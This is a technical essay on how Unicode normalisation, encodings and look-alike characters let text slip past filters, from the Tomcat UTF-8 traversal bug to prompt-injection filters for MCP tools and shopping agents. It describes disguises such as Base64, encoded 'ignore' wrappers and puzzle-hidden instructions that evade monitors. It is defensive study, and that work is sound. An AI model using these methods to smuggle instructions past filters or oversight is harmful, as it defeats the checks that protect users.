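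Some versions of the Unicode Standard before 5.2 let programs delete noncharacters and still claim that they had not changed the text's interpretation. In an example SEI quotes from a Unicode report, a gateway that blocks "delete" lets "deXlete" through, where X is a noncharacter, and a program behind the gateway then drops the X, leaving "delete". According to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, nobody has maintained the quoted report since 2014, and some of its advice may be misleading. On this point, though, it agrees with the current standard.

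SEI recommends replacing noncharacters with the replacement character � before the check, which keeps the two halves of the tag apart. Its sample code replaces every code point that is unassigned in Java's version of Unicode, so it also replaces valid characters added in later versions.

### Different encodings and the Tomcat vulnerability

The bytes 4B 69 C3 9F spell "Kiß" in UTF-8 but "KiÃŸ" in Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European languages. If a filter decodes them as Windows-1252 and the browser decodes them as UTF-8, the filter finds no "kiss" in a text that the browser displays as "Kiß". OpenSSF describes a more serious case in which a web page declared a Korean encoding that the Chrome browser did not support, so Chrome read the page as Windows-1252. Text that would have been harmless in the Korean encoding became code, and the browser ran it.

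Two programs can also disagree when both use UTF-8. UTF-8 has a one-byte form for a full stop, whose code point fits into seven bits. A two-byte sequence has room for 11 bits, so a sender can store the same seven bits there after four zeros. A check that looks for the ordinary byte misses this longer form. As the Unicode Consortium explains, Unicode 3.1 therefore forbade programs to interpret longer forms of any of the first 65,536 code points.

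Years later, Java still accepted them. NVD's *CVE-2008-5351* lists the flaw in several generations of Sun's Java, up to version 6 Update 10. Tomcat, a web server for Java applications, depended on Java's decoder, and Apache Tomcat's security page describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2008-2938. If an administrator had set Tomcat to read web addresses as UTF-8, an attacker could use malformed addresses for directory traversal and reach files within the application's own folder or, if the application could follow links to other folders, the server's entire file system.

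Taschner (2008) described an attack that required both settings in *Apache Tomcat UTF8 Directory Traversal Vulnerability*, a CERT Coordination Center notice dated 19 August, and warned that exploit code was already public. Three weeks later, Thomas (2008) reported in *CVE-2008-2938* that the UTF-8 setting alone was enough to expose files such as an application's configuration. Tomcat's security team raised the severity rating from moderate to important.

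In the notation above, let N decode bytes as the standard requires, so that the malformed sequence becomes �. The normalised path then contains no `..`, so a filter that followed the standard exactly would have let the address through. But Java's decoder turned the sequence into an ordinary full stop, and the raw path led to the parent folder. Even the weaker condition failed, because the raw string was harmful and its normal form was not.

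Apache Tomcat's developers list the case under "Not a vulnerability in Tomcat" because the fault lay in Java. They still reported it as a Tomcat vulnerability until Java vendors released updates, because it affected versions from several vendors. They also added a workaround to Tomcat that protects against this error and any similar ones remaining in Java's decoding.

An earlier entry, CVE-2007-0450, concerns proxies, servers that stand in front of Tomcat and forward only requests for certain applications. Tomcat accepted backslashes and percent-encoded slashes as path separators. A proxy might treat them as ordinary characters and forward a request that Tomcat resolved to an application the proxy was meant to block. Tomcat now rejects these separators unless an administrator allows them. But its developers concluded that nobody can guarantee Tomcat and a proxy will treat every address alike,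 so administrators should secure Tomcat as if the proxy restricted nothing.

### Different case rules

Turkish has a dotted i, with the capital İ, and a dotless ı, with the capital I. Unicode's default case rules pair i with I, as English does. W3C warns that these defaults don't suit every language, citing the Turkish city name Diyarbakır, which contains both i and ı.

The Turkish city name "diyarbakır" is written "DİYARBAKIR" in capitals. Turkish rules convert the capitals back to "diyarbakır", but Unicode's default folding adds a combining dot to the first i and changes the dotless I into a dotted i. Default folding leaves the lowercase spelling unchanged, so a filter that applies it to both the text and the blocklist still doesn't match the two spellings.

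English words can be affected too. On a server with Turkish language settings, lower-casing turns "KISS" into "kıss", which a filter for "kiss" misses. With the default rules, a sender can get past the filter by writing "kıss" directly, because default folding leaves ı unchanged even though its capital is I. This is an exception to the rule that case variants fold alike. If a later program prints headings in capitals, the reader sees "KISS". The automaton check described above finds this gap when P is the conversion to capitals and D includes the texts that contain "KISS".

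Sometimes nobody outside the downstream reader can find out which rules it applies. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) points out that there is no way to ask an email server whether it treats "Mark" and "mark" as the same mailbox. Some software therefore keeps lists of providers known to ignore case.

### Invisible characters

If the filter keeps an invisible character that the reader drops, a forbidden word can get through in pieces, as in "deXlete", where X stands for the invisible character. The opposite mismatch can also happen when two programs use sequences of invisible characters as a code. A filter that deletes these characters from its copy checks only the visible text around them, such as a greeting, while the receiving program decodes the hidden message.

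A filter can't simply ban invisible characters, because some languages need them, as in the earlier example of the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies". In Sinhala, the name Sri Lanka contains a zero-width joiner, and removing it makes the first syllable look wrong, according to the Unicode Consortium.

Unicode 15.0 removed both joiners from its recommended characters for identifiers, such as user names. Software can still allow them, but only where they normally change how the text looks. For example, a non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. The Unicode Consortium states these rules as regular expressions, so a filter can build them into its automaton. The filter can then delete a non-joiner from the middle of "spam", where it has no effect, and keep the one that distinguishes the two Persian words. The rules are too permissive for Tamil, which needs a joiner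 in only one case. Most of the other Tamil sequences they permit look the same without it.

### Look-alike letters

The word "ѕсоре" is written in five Cyrillic letters but looks like the English word "scope". NFKC doesn't merge the two because, as the Unicode Consortium explains, compatibility equivalence applies only to variants of the same abstract character, such as a plain and a bold H. The Latin c and the Cyrillic с, which stands for the sound s, are different letters. Merging letters by shape would also break case conversion, since the Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B but its lowercase form is в, not b.

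To compare strings by appearance, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a skeleton for every string:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete the ignorable characters, which include the zero-width joiners.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, a character or sequence chosen to represent everything that looks like it.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

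Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton, as both spellings of "scope" do. If a string contains letters from a right-to-left script such as Hebrew, the program first puts its characters in the order they appear on screen. Without such letters, computing the skeleton involves only homomorphisms and NFD, so the pullback of every regular blocked set is regular.

The skeleton, NFKC and case folding treat many characters differently:

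| Character | Full case folding | NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic с | с | с | c |
| Dotless ı | ı | ı | i |
| œ | œ | œ | oe |
| Digit 1 | 1 | 1 | l |
| Capital I | i | I | l |
| Bold mathematical 𝐈 | 𝐈 | I | l |
| Long s (ſ) | s | s | f |

The look-alike table maps the long s (ſ) to f because the two look similar in old print. A filter that compares only skeletons, the strings this table produces, therefore misses "kiſs", while case folding turns ſ into s and catches it. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo lists the characters, including the long s, that the table and NFKC map to different Latin letters or digits. Most are decorative forms of I, 0 and 1. The conflicts disappear if a program applies NFKC first, because the table then never receives these characters.

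Combining skeletons with case folding is harder. The skeleton of "KISS" is "KlSS", with a lowercase L, so folding afterwards gives "klss" and the filter misses the word. If folding comes first, the filter misses "ВOOK" written with a Cyrillic В, because folding turns that letter into в, which doesn't look like a b. To catch both words, a filter has to check both orders.

The look-alike data is also limited because whether two characters look alike depends on the font and the person reading. The mapping also treats similarity as transitive. If a resembles b and b resembles c, then a and c get the same prototype, even if nobody would confuse them. The Unicode Consortium accepts some odd results for this reason. For example, it merges the dotted and dotless i because they look the same under an acute accent, although this erases the distinction between them in "Diyarbakır".

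Unicode's confusables data doesn't link the two spellings of the Tamil word "shri", which look identical on common systems, because it maps single characters to lookalike characters or sequences but doesn't map one sequence to another. Unlike normalisation, the mappings can also change between versions, so a program that stores skeletons (the mapped forms of strings) has to recompute them after an update.

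The test flags many legitimate words because many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike, so a match doesn't prove that anyone intended a disguise. The name "circle" in Latin letters is reasonable for a site under .com, and its Cyrillic look-alike is reasonable under the Russian ending .рф. Either name becomes suspicious only under the other's ending, and a filter that receives the name without its ending can't detect the swap.

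### Passing on the normalised text

The filter doesn't need the agreement condition if it forwards N(x) instead of x. The reader then acts on R(N(x)). If N(x) isn't in B, coverage implies that it is harmless, however the reader would have understood x. In the Tomcat case, a filter that decoded the address according to the standard and re-encoded the result would have left no overlong sequences for Java to decode incorrectly.

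Coverage must still hold for the actual reader. If the reader decodes or rewrites the text again, B must include the strings that become harmful as a result. No step between the filter and the reader may change the text unless the definition of R includes that step.

The drawback of forwarding normalised text is that every reader receives altered text. If N is NFC, this does little harm, because the forwarded text is canonically equivalent to the original. But NFC removes few disguises, and normalisers that remove more of them also lose more information. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which helps to identify the text's core meaning but can also remove distinctions that matter.

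NFKC turns 2⁹, which is 512, into 29. It also replaces bold, script and other special letters with plain ones, even though a formula may use a script H and a plain H for different quantities. Text in some older encodings changes when it is converted to NFKC and back.

All four normal forms leave code unchanged if it contains only ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits and symbols). But normalisation can turn a line that replaces the single character ﬁ with the letters "fi" into one that replaces "fi" with "fi", which does nothing. Case folding is worse for code. In Python, it turns the value `True` into `true`, which the language doesn't define.

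Deleting all joiners would misspell Sri Lanka and make the two Persian words identical for every reader. Skeletons are even less suitable for normalising text. The Unicode Consortium describes them as a hodgepodge of different scripts and says that software should "definitely not" use them to normalise identifiers. For example, if a user name contained the digit 1, its skeleton would contain an l instead.

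As a compromise, a filter can forward a mildly normalised text and match against a more heavily normalised copy. For example, it might forward the NFC form and fold case only in the copy. The agreement condition then has to hold only for the extra steps applied to the copy, which must not make a harmful forwarded text look harmless.

### Rejecting text that isn't in normal form

The filter can also let x through only if N(x) = x and x isn't in B. R(x) and R(N(x)) are then the same for every text that passes, so the guarantee is as strong as when the filter forwards the normalised text. The reader also receives exactly what the sender wrote.

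Rejecting unnormalised text can also make the automaton much smaller. For NFD, the filter doesn't have to compute how a disordered run of marks would be sorted, because it rejects any text that contains one. If the blocklist automaton has n states, running it alongside the quick check for NFD takes at most 256 × n states. For a five-state automaton, that is 1,280 states, while the upper bound for the pullback is a number with 889 digits.

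NFD would be a poor choice for ordinary messages, however, because most text has its accented letters in composed form and the filter would reject every composed é. NFC is more practical because checking for it is fast, and text that uses only ASCII or the common Western European characters up to U+00FF always passes. The rule still rejects some legitimate text, such as a Hindi message that writes the letter qa as the single code point U+0958 instead of as two code points.

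With more aggressive normalisers, rejection makes sense only for identifiers. If N folds case, the filter rejects every sentence that starts with a capital, and if N is the skeleton, it rejects every text that contains the digit 1.

The Unicode Consortium's security profile for email addresses requires the part before the @ sign to be in NFKC. The display name in quotation marks only has to be in NFC, but it may not contain more than four accents or similar marks in a row. Instead of refusing an address that breaks the rules, a program can let the owner appeal or display the address with a wavy underline as a warning.

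To catch look-alike characters, a filter can reject names that mix scripts, such as "Сirсlе", in which three of the six letters are Cyrillic. The stricter levels in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* allow common combinations such as Latin with Japanese, but not Latin with Cyrillic or Greek, so they exclude names such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "HλLF-LIFE". The rule misses "ѕсоре" because all five letters are Cyrillic. The method paultendo recommends catches it by applying NFKC and then rejecting any name that contains a non-Latin character resembling a Latin letter. This also rejects most Russian names written in Cyrillic, so the method suits only sites that already require Latin user names.

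Rejection also works for ambiguities other than spelling. Some web requests give two different values for their length, and a firewall and a server may use different ones. According to the Apache Tomcat project, an attacker could use this to obtain information from other people's requests. Tomcat now answers any such request with an error, so it no longer matters which value another program uses.

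### Checking several versions of the same text

If the text has to arrive unchanged and the filter can't reject unusual spellings, the filter can check several versions of the text. With normalisers N₁ to Nₖ, one of which can leave x unchanged, it refuses x if any of the results is in B. Assuming coverage for each version, the filter is safe if every harmful text is still harmful in at least one version. For "KISS" and "kıss", for instance, it can check the default folding, the Turkish folding and a copy in capitals, with the blocklist entry converted in the same way.

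A finite union of regular pullbacks is regular, as with several decoders. For a single blocklist automaton with n states, checking both the raw text and its folded form takes at most n² states. The raw text also keeps signs that normalisation removes, such as consecutive variation selectors.

Checking more versions of a text can cause more false alarms, because the filter refuses a harmless text if any version matches. The filter may also need a separate version for each combination of normalisation steps. Suppose it removes hyphens in one copy and replaces look-alike letters in another. If someone writes "k-і-s-s" with a Cyrillic і, the first copy still contains the Cyrillic letter and the second still contains the hyphens. Only a copy that has gone through both steps contains "kiss". With ten optional steps in a fixed order, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and many more if the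 order can vary.

A long list of normalisation steps helps only if it covers what the downstream reader does to the text. If the reader is a program, an engineer can look this up or test it. A language model can work out a spelling or an encoding that nobody put on the list, and its reading may depend on the rest of the conversation. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) argues that safeguards which look for explicit strings miss the meaning that a model infers, and recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a program has classified it again. If the model does the decoding itself, a filter on its input never receives the decoded text.

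## Filters around language models: what has been measured

The disguises that a language model can work out for itself include misspelt words, words with spaces between the letters, Chinese written in Latin letters, and common encodings such as Base64. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents, sorts such disguises into types and pairs each with a harmless text of the same form. Four of its pairs are:

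| Disguise | Suspicious text | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Percent-encoding | a request for attack steps in which "SQL" appears as `%53%51%4c` | a question about why web addresses write a space as `%20` |
| Chinese in Latin letters | "po jie mi ma" (crack the password) | "ni hao ma", for pronunciation practice |
| Stray characters | "cra7bck pa3dssword" | a question about order A7B3D |
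| Substitution rule in the message | "replace '-' with '<'", followed by coded text | "replace 'old_name' with 'new_name'" |

The last disguise is the hardest for a normaliser, because the user defines the code within the conversation. If a user writes "from now on, 'apple' means 'spam'", every later message about apples has a second meaning, which a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect. The agreement condition from the previous section then fails for any normaliser written in advance.

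### A rule layer, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, such as calendars and databases. The model reads the tools' descriptions and outputs, so an attacker can hide instructions in them, a form of prompt injection. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited CASCADE, their own filter against such attacks, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026). They published their first results in April 2026 and have revised them twice since.

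CASCADE's standalone rule engine normalises the text and runs seven decoders. All of its steps have regular pullbacks, provided that each decoder runs a fixed number of times:

| Step | Why the pullback is regular |
|---|---|
| NFKD | decomposition is a homomorphism, and the construction with effects handles sorting |
| Look-alike letters to Latin letters | string homomorphism |
| Digits to letters, such as 4 to a | string homomorphism |
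| ROT13 (moves each letter 13 places) | string homomorphism |
| Percent, octal, hexadecimal and Unicode escapes, HTML entities | a transducer holds back one unfinished code |
| Base64 | a transducer, once a regular rule fixes where the encoded part starts and ends |
| Compressing repeated characters | a transducer records the last character |
| Lower-casing | a transducer handles the final sigma |

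The engine then matches 93 regular expressions against four views of the text: the original, the normalised text, a view with repeated characters compressed, and a lower-case view. There are 372 combinations of pattern and view. If the patterns contain no backreferences, the set of input texts that each combination matches is regular, and so is the union of these sets.

The engine uses more than pattern matches to decide whether to flag a text. It also looks for terms such as "ignore" and "password", labels the text as a direct, indirect or hybrid attack or none of these, and computes a risk score from 0 to 100. Words such as "debug" and "explain" can suppress weak signals. The engine flags the text if it has an attack label or a score above 50. As long as the label and score depend only on which patterns and terms occur, the decision combines finitely many regular tests, so the set of flagged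 texts is regular. In principle, an engineer could then run the regression check on the whole engine.

The order of the steps also matters. The percent-encoded form of "spam" is `%73%70%61%6D`. If the digit mapping runs first and turns 7 into t and 0 into o, the second code becomes `%to`, which the percent-decoder does not decode. The decoders therefore have to run before the digit mapping or on a separate copy of the text. Compression can also stop patterns from matching. If it keeps one letter of each run, "password" becomes "pasword", so a pattern with the normal spelling never matches in that view. That pattern then misses "passssword" in all four views.

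### What the audit measured

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran three configurations of CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign. The first used only the rule engine. The second used the full pipeline, which also compares each text's meaning with known examples and can refer doubtful cases to a person. The third added a local language model to review some of these cases.

| Configuration | Attacks flagged | Benign texts flagged | Attacks denied | Benign texts denied | Median time |
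|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | 61.05% | 6.05% | 61.05% | 6.05% | 0.63 ms |
| Pipeline | 94.77% | 11.70% | 0.80% | 1.51% | 11.59 ms |
| Pipeline with model review | 94.77% | 11.70% | 42.28% | 4.73% | 34.36 ms |

The flagged columns count referrals as well as denials. Without the reviewing model, the pipeline referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which would be too many for most services. The reviewing model took about 2.5 seconds for each of the 1,628 texts it received. It turned 1,492 referrals into denials and cleared none, because its favourable verdicts had no effect in this setup.

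The first version of the paper presented the rule engine's results as those of the complete system and ranked them against other defences. The second version corrected this but treated the three configurations as one system with parts added. When the researchers compared individual decisions, they found that the pipeline's rule module was different from the standalone engine. It flagged 3,707 texts, 801 of them benign, while the standalone engine flagged 2,216. The rise from 61% to 95% therefore can't be attributed to the comparison of meaning.

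The test data also made detection look easier than it was. In 65.6% of the records, the text was inside one of five fixed wrappers, four of which contained only attacks and the fifth only benign texts. A rule that checked only for the four attack wrappers would catch 72.84% of the attacks with no false alarms, which beats the 93 patterns. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the rule engine caught 43.48% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 6.01%, and the pipeline caught 85.84% with a false-alarm rate of 21.13%.

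One of the wrappers contains `%69%67%6e%6f%72%65`, the percent-encoded word "ignore". The rule engine has a percent-decoder and "ignore" is one of its search terms, yet it flagged only 449 of the 826 texts with this wrapper. The rules probably treat the decoded word alone as weak evidence, since they would otherwise flag harmless text such as "ignore my last email".

The audit also found that identical texts could receive different verdicts. The pipeline denied twelve malicious texts near the start of the run but only referred them when they came up again, because it used different thresholds for its first requests. Such a filter has no pullback in the sense used so far, since its verdict doesn't depend on the text alone. Another component, which should have checked the model's answers, received the first 100 characters of the input instead. This component caused all 23 denials of benign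 texts in the second configuration, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

These figures probably overstate CASCADE's performance, because its developers chose the thresholds on the same data. They also can't show how much normalisation contributes, since every configuration used it and 77.4% of the texts were pure ASCII.

### A scanner for shopping agents

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, studied AI agents that shop and pay through Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). A dishonest merchant can put instructions for the agent into a product description. The researchers' scanner looks for them in three ways: it measures similarity to a set of harmless texts, matches 13 regular expressions, and checks for suspicious combinations, such as two email addresses together with a phrase about retrieving payment methods. They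 report which disguises it catches:

| Disguise | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, full-width letters | caught |
| Zero-width characters, HTML entities | caught |
| Spanish, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Hebrew | caught |
| Code blocks, HTML and XML comments | caught |
| An identifier split across several fields | partly caught |
| Base64, percent-encoding | missed |
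| Double percent-encoding, gzip inside Base64, scripts in data addresses | not tested |

The table records whether the scanner caught each disguise, but not how often. The two clear misses are among the easiest to fix because each decoder needs only a small transducer for a single pass. For the untested combinations, Louck and colleagues suggest running the decoders until the text stops changing and scanning it again at every level. As with any nested decoding, the scanner would need to limit depth and output size.

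The scanner used by Louck and colleagues blocked none of 1,000 harmless shopping carts. On 50 more varied texts, including return policies, developer documentation and reviews full of emoji, it wrongly blocked six (12%, 95% confidence interval 5.6% to 23.8%). Two of the six were Hebrew policy texts containing words such as "must", two were code examples that mentioned payments, and two were tutorials with numbered steps. Louck and colleagues expect tuning to bring the rate down to 2% or less, but haven't shown this yet. Paraphrased instructions often got past the scanner, which the team uses only as a second line of defence.

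### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of encoding without decoding the text. Byte-pair encoding gives long tokens to strings that were frequent in its training text, so it cuts encoded text into short pieces. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token.

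Their filter flags any text whose average falls below a threshold. They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections, each in its original form and in five disguises: Base64, binary code, the Caesar cipher, reversed text, and digits substituted for letters.

| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all disguises | Accuracy, reversed text |
|---|---|---|---|
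| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 99.1% |

The thresholds were set on the same prompts used to measure accuracy, so results on new text may be somewhat worse. The false-alarm rate matters more than the accuracy and can be estimated from the published figures. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the accuracy is 99.6% for each of the other four disguises. These identical figures suggest that nearly all the errors are the same ordinary prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, the filter flags about 0.8% of ordinary prompts, because the error rate is 0.4% and half of the texts in each comparison are ordinary. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would then block about 8,000 of them by mistake.

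The method fails on Chinese and Arabic because ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan propose detecting such text with the older GPT-2 tokeniser, which splits most Chinese and Arabic characters into fragments. For example, it splits the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") into six tokens. Decoding each token separately gives at least six characters, more than in the original text. For the English prompts and their disguised versions, the decoded pieces have the same total length as the original. The filter can therefore exempt Chinese and Arabic from the threshold, but Zychlinski and Kainan did not study disguised text in these languages.

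A long harmless passage can also hide a short encoded one by raising the average number of characters per token. To prevent this, the filter can check a sliding window of, say, five tokens. Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate the sliding window with one prompt but don't measure its false alarms, and short words could cause many. If the tokens are "I", " am", " at", " it" and ".", the window has 11 characters, or 2.2 per token, which is below all four thresholds.

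The windowed version is a regular filter on tokens, because an automaton only has to store the last few token lengths. The version with an average over the whole text is not. Take a text of m one-character tokens followed by n four-character tokens. With a threshold of 2.92, the filter flags it exactly when

m + 4n < 2.92(m + n), that is, when 1.08n < 1.92m.

An automaton would have to compare two unbounded counts. A program with a single running total can do this easily, but the regular-language guarantees don't apply to such a program.

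Even an accurate count detects encoding rather than harm. The SingGuard-NSFA examples include a harmless request to decode "Hello World" from Base64, which a filter that refuses all text with short tokens would also refuse. It may be better to use the count to choose which texts get a slower check.

### Classifiers that read normalised text

The slower check is often a learned classifier, a model trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. Classifiers can recognise wordings that nobody put on a blocklist, but many fail on encoded text. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64 when a decoding step came first. Without that step, it caught 7 of them, and the average probability of harm it assigned fell from 0.63 to 0.09.

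The same classifier did worse on 60 harmful prompts that changed the structure of a request instead of encoding it, catching none at its usual threshold of 0.25. It caught all 60 at 0.03, but a lower threshold usually flags more harmless text too. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction within one set of four types of disguise. Normalisation can undo three of them, while the fourth works through meaning.

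Normalising at the right stage can matter as much as normalising at all. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a classifier that detects AI-written text. An earlier version normalised both the training data and the texts to be checked. This removed disguised examples that the classifier could have learned from, so the current version trains on raw text and normalises only the texts it checks.

This classifier's normaliser also avoids the enormous automaton that sorting combining marks can require. It replaces look-alikes and typographic variants, applies NFKD, deletes the combining marks, and then applies NFC. NFKD sorts the marks, but their order does not matter because the next step deletes them. NFKD and the deletion together are therefore a string homomorphism, so an automaton that reads their output can be converted into one that reads their input without adding states.

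Tests with encoded prompts need harmless examples too, because a model or filter that refuses everything in Cyrillic look-alikes gets a perfect score if all the test prompts are harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) sets out a test with both harmful and harmless requests in each encoding, and a separate task that requires the model to decode and restate the text. The decoding task distinguishes a model that recognises a harmful request from one that can't read it.

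### Why no filter can cover every reversible code

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined whether a filter could classify a model's outputs by their meaning, whatever form they take. They start from the seemingly reasonable requirement that if an output x is unacceptable, and the user can undo a reversible code g, then the coded text g(x) is unacceptable too. They also assume the model can apply any such code the user specifies.

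Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the output and doesn't know which codes the user can undo must either accept every text up to the maximum length or refuse every one. Suppose a is an acceptable text and b an unacceptable one. One code swaps a and b and leaves all other texts unchanged. If the model writes b in this code, the output is a. The filter can't tell whether a is meant literally or stands for b, so it must refuse a to meet the requirement. The same argument applies to every acceptable text, so the filter must refuse them all.

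Adding decoders can't solve this, because for any text and any forbidden string, some reversible code turns one into the other. A filter that blocked every text that any reversible code could decode into a forbidden string would therefore block all text.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because a user who specifies a swap between a and b must already know b and so learns nothing new from the model. The practical concern is encryption, where the user can specify the code without knowing what the model will write. The theorem's assumption about the model was doubtful in 2023, when models often made calculation errors, but Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to a code interpreter could satisfy it.

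The result also doesn't cover filters that see the whole conversation, because they may see the user's instructions for the code. These filters face a different difficulty, because a prompt can contain a program and, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory, but Glukhov and colleagues note that checking what programs do is also hard in practice, as decades of work on virus detection show.

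The theorem doesn't apply to rules about the form of a text. An automaton can exactly enforce the rule "The output must not contain the word spam", because the rule doesn't cover coded versions of the word. The theorem shows that a filter is inadequate when the reader knows a code that the filter doesn't decode.

### Filters that are faster than the model

Companies usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model behind it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

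The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version the proof uses, the puzzle consists of two numbers, n and r. The solver has to square r a fixed number of times, t, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Researchers believe there is no shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of n. The puzzle's maker chose these primes and so can use a shortcut.

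For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker knows the factors and can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the maker only has to compute 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large to factor, and t is large enough to keep a solver busy for a chosen time.

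Ball and colleagues encrypt an instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. They hide the puzzle and the encrypted text in the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers these choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

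The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for a hidden message.
- The model behaves as the proof requires, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived.

The last assumption limits the result the most. The theorem proves that there is a harmful model for which every fast filter fails, but this may not hold for the models companies sell today, which weren't built to solve puzzles hidden in prompts. Two related theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, but they apply only to a model that shares a secret key with the attacker or has a published public key.

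Another of their theorems concerns filters that rewrite the prompt, as a filter does when it forwards normalised text. It connects rewriting to watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, so can a hidden instruction. Rewriting therefore gives no general protection against such models unless it changes the text enough to destroy the watermark.

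Ball and colleagues also construct a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient output filter works, even one that runs longer than the model. They note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise in the output. The result therefore doesn't affect a filter that looks for a customer's card number, but it may affect one that has to predict the consequences of a long business plan. From their results, they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The theorems support this as a claim about guarantees for arbitrary models, but don't establish how much a filter reduces the risk from a particular model.

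### Restricting outputs and actions

Neither result rules out more restrictive systems. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a model that summarises emails could choose from a fixed list of templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", while separate software fills in the details. People can check every template on a short list, and an encrypted message is very unlikely to match one. If a regular pattern describes each field, the set of possible outputs is also regular. However, the model can no longer write freely, and even the choice between two templates can carry one bit of information.

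Glukhov and colleagues also propose access control, which limits what a model can do after reading untrusted text. Every user, model, tool and file gets a level of trust. A tool accepts instructions only from its level or higher, and a model may not read files below its level. A model that reads unknown web pages therefore has to run at a low level, where it can't send instructions to a trusted user's email program, whether or not a filter detects the instructions on the page. Strict levels also block useful information, such as a summary of the page, so they use checked templates to pass it to higher levels.

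Louck and colleagues tested a defence of this kind for shopping agents. When the agent displays products, the software records each one with its price. Before payment, it compares the signed cart with this record and rejects any item that wasn't shown, any changed price, and any total that doesn't add up. In their tests, these checks rejected all seven types of altered cart and produced no false alarms. The checks don't use the product description, so they work the same way however the merchant encoded or phrased the instruction.

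The structural checks can't detect when a merchant manipulates the agent's choice between products that were actually on display. A merchant can claim that the cheaper of two suitable products has been discontinued, and the agent may then buy the more expensive one at its correct price. The claim contains no instruction that a pattern could match. All 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind passed the checks. Louck and colleagues therefore added a rule that asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one and the user hasn't set a budget. The rule caught all 68, but it only helps if users read the question before they agree. Among legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it asked for confirmation in all 16 without a budget and in none of the eight with one.
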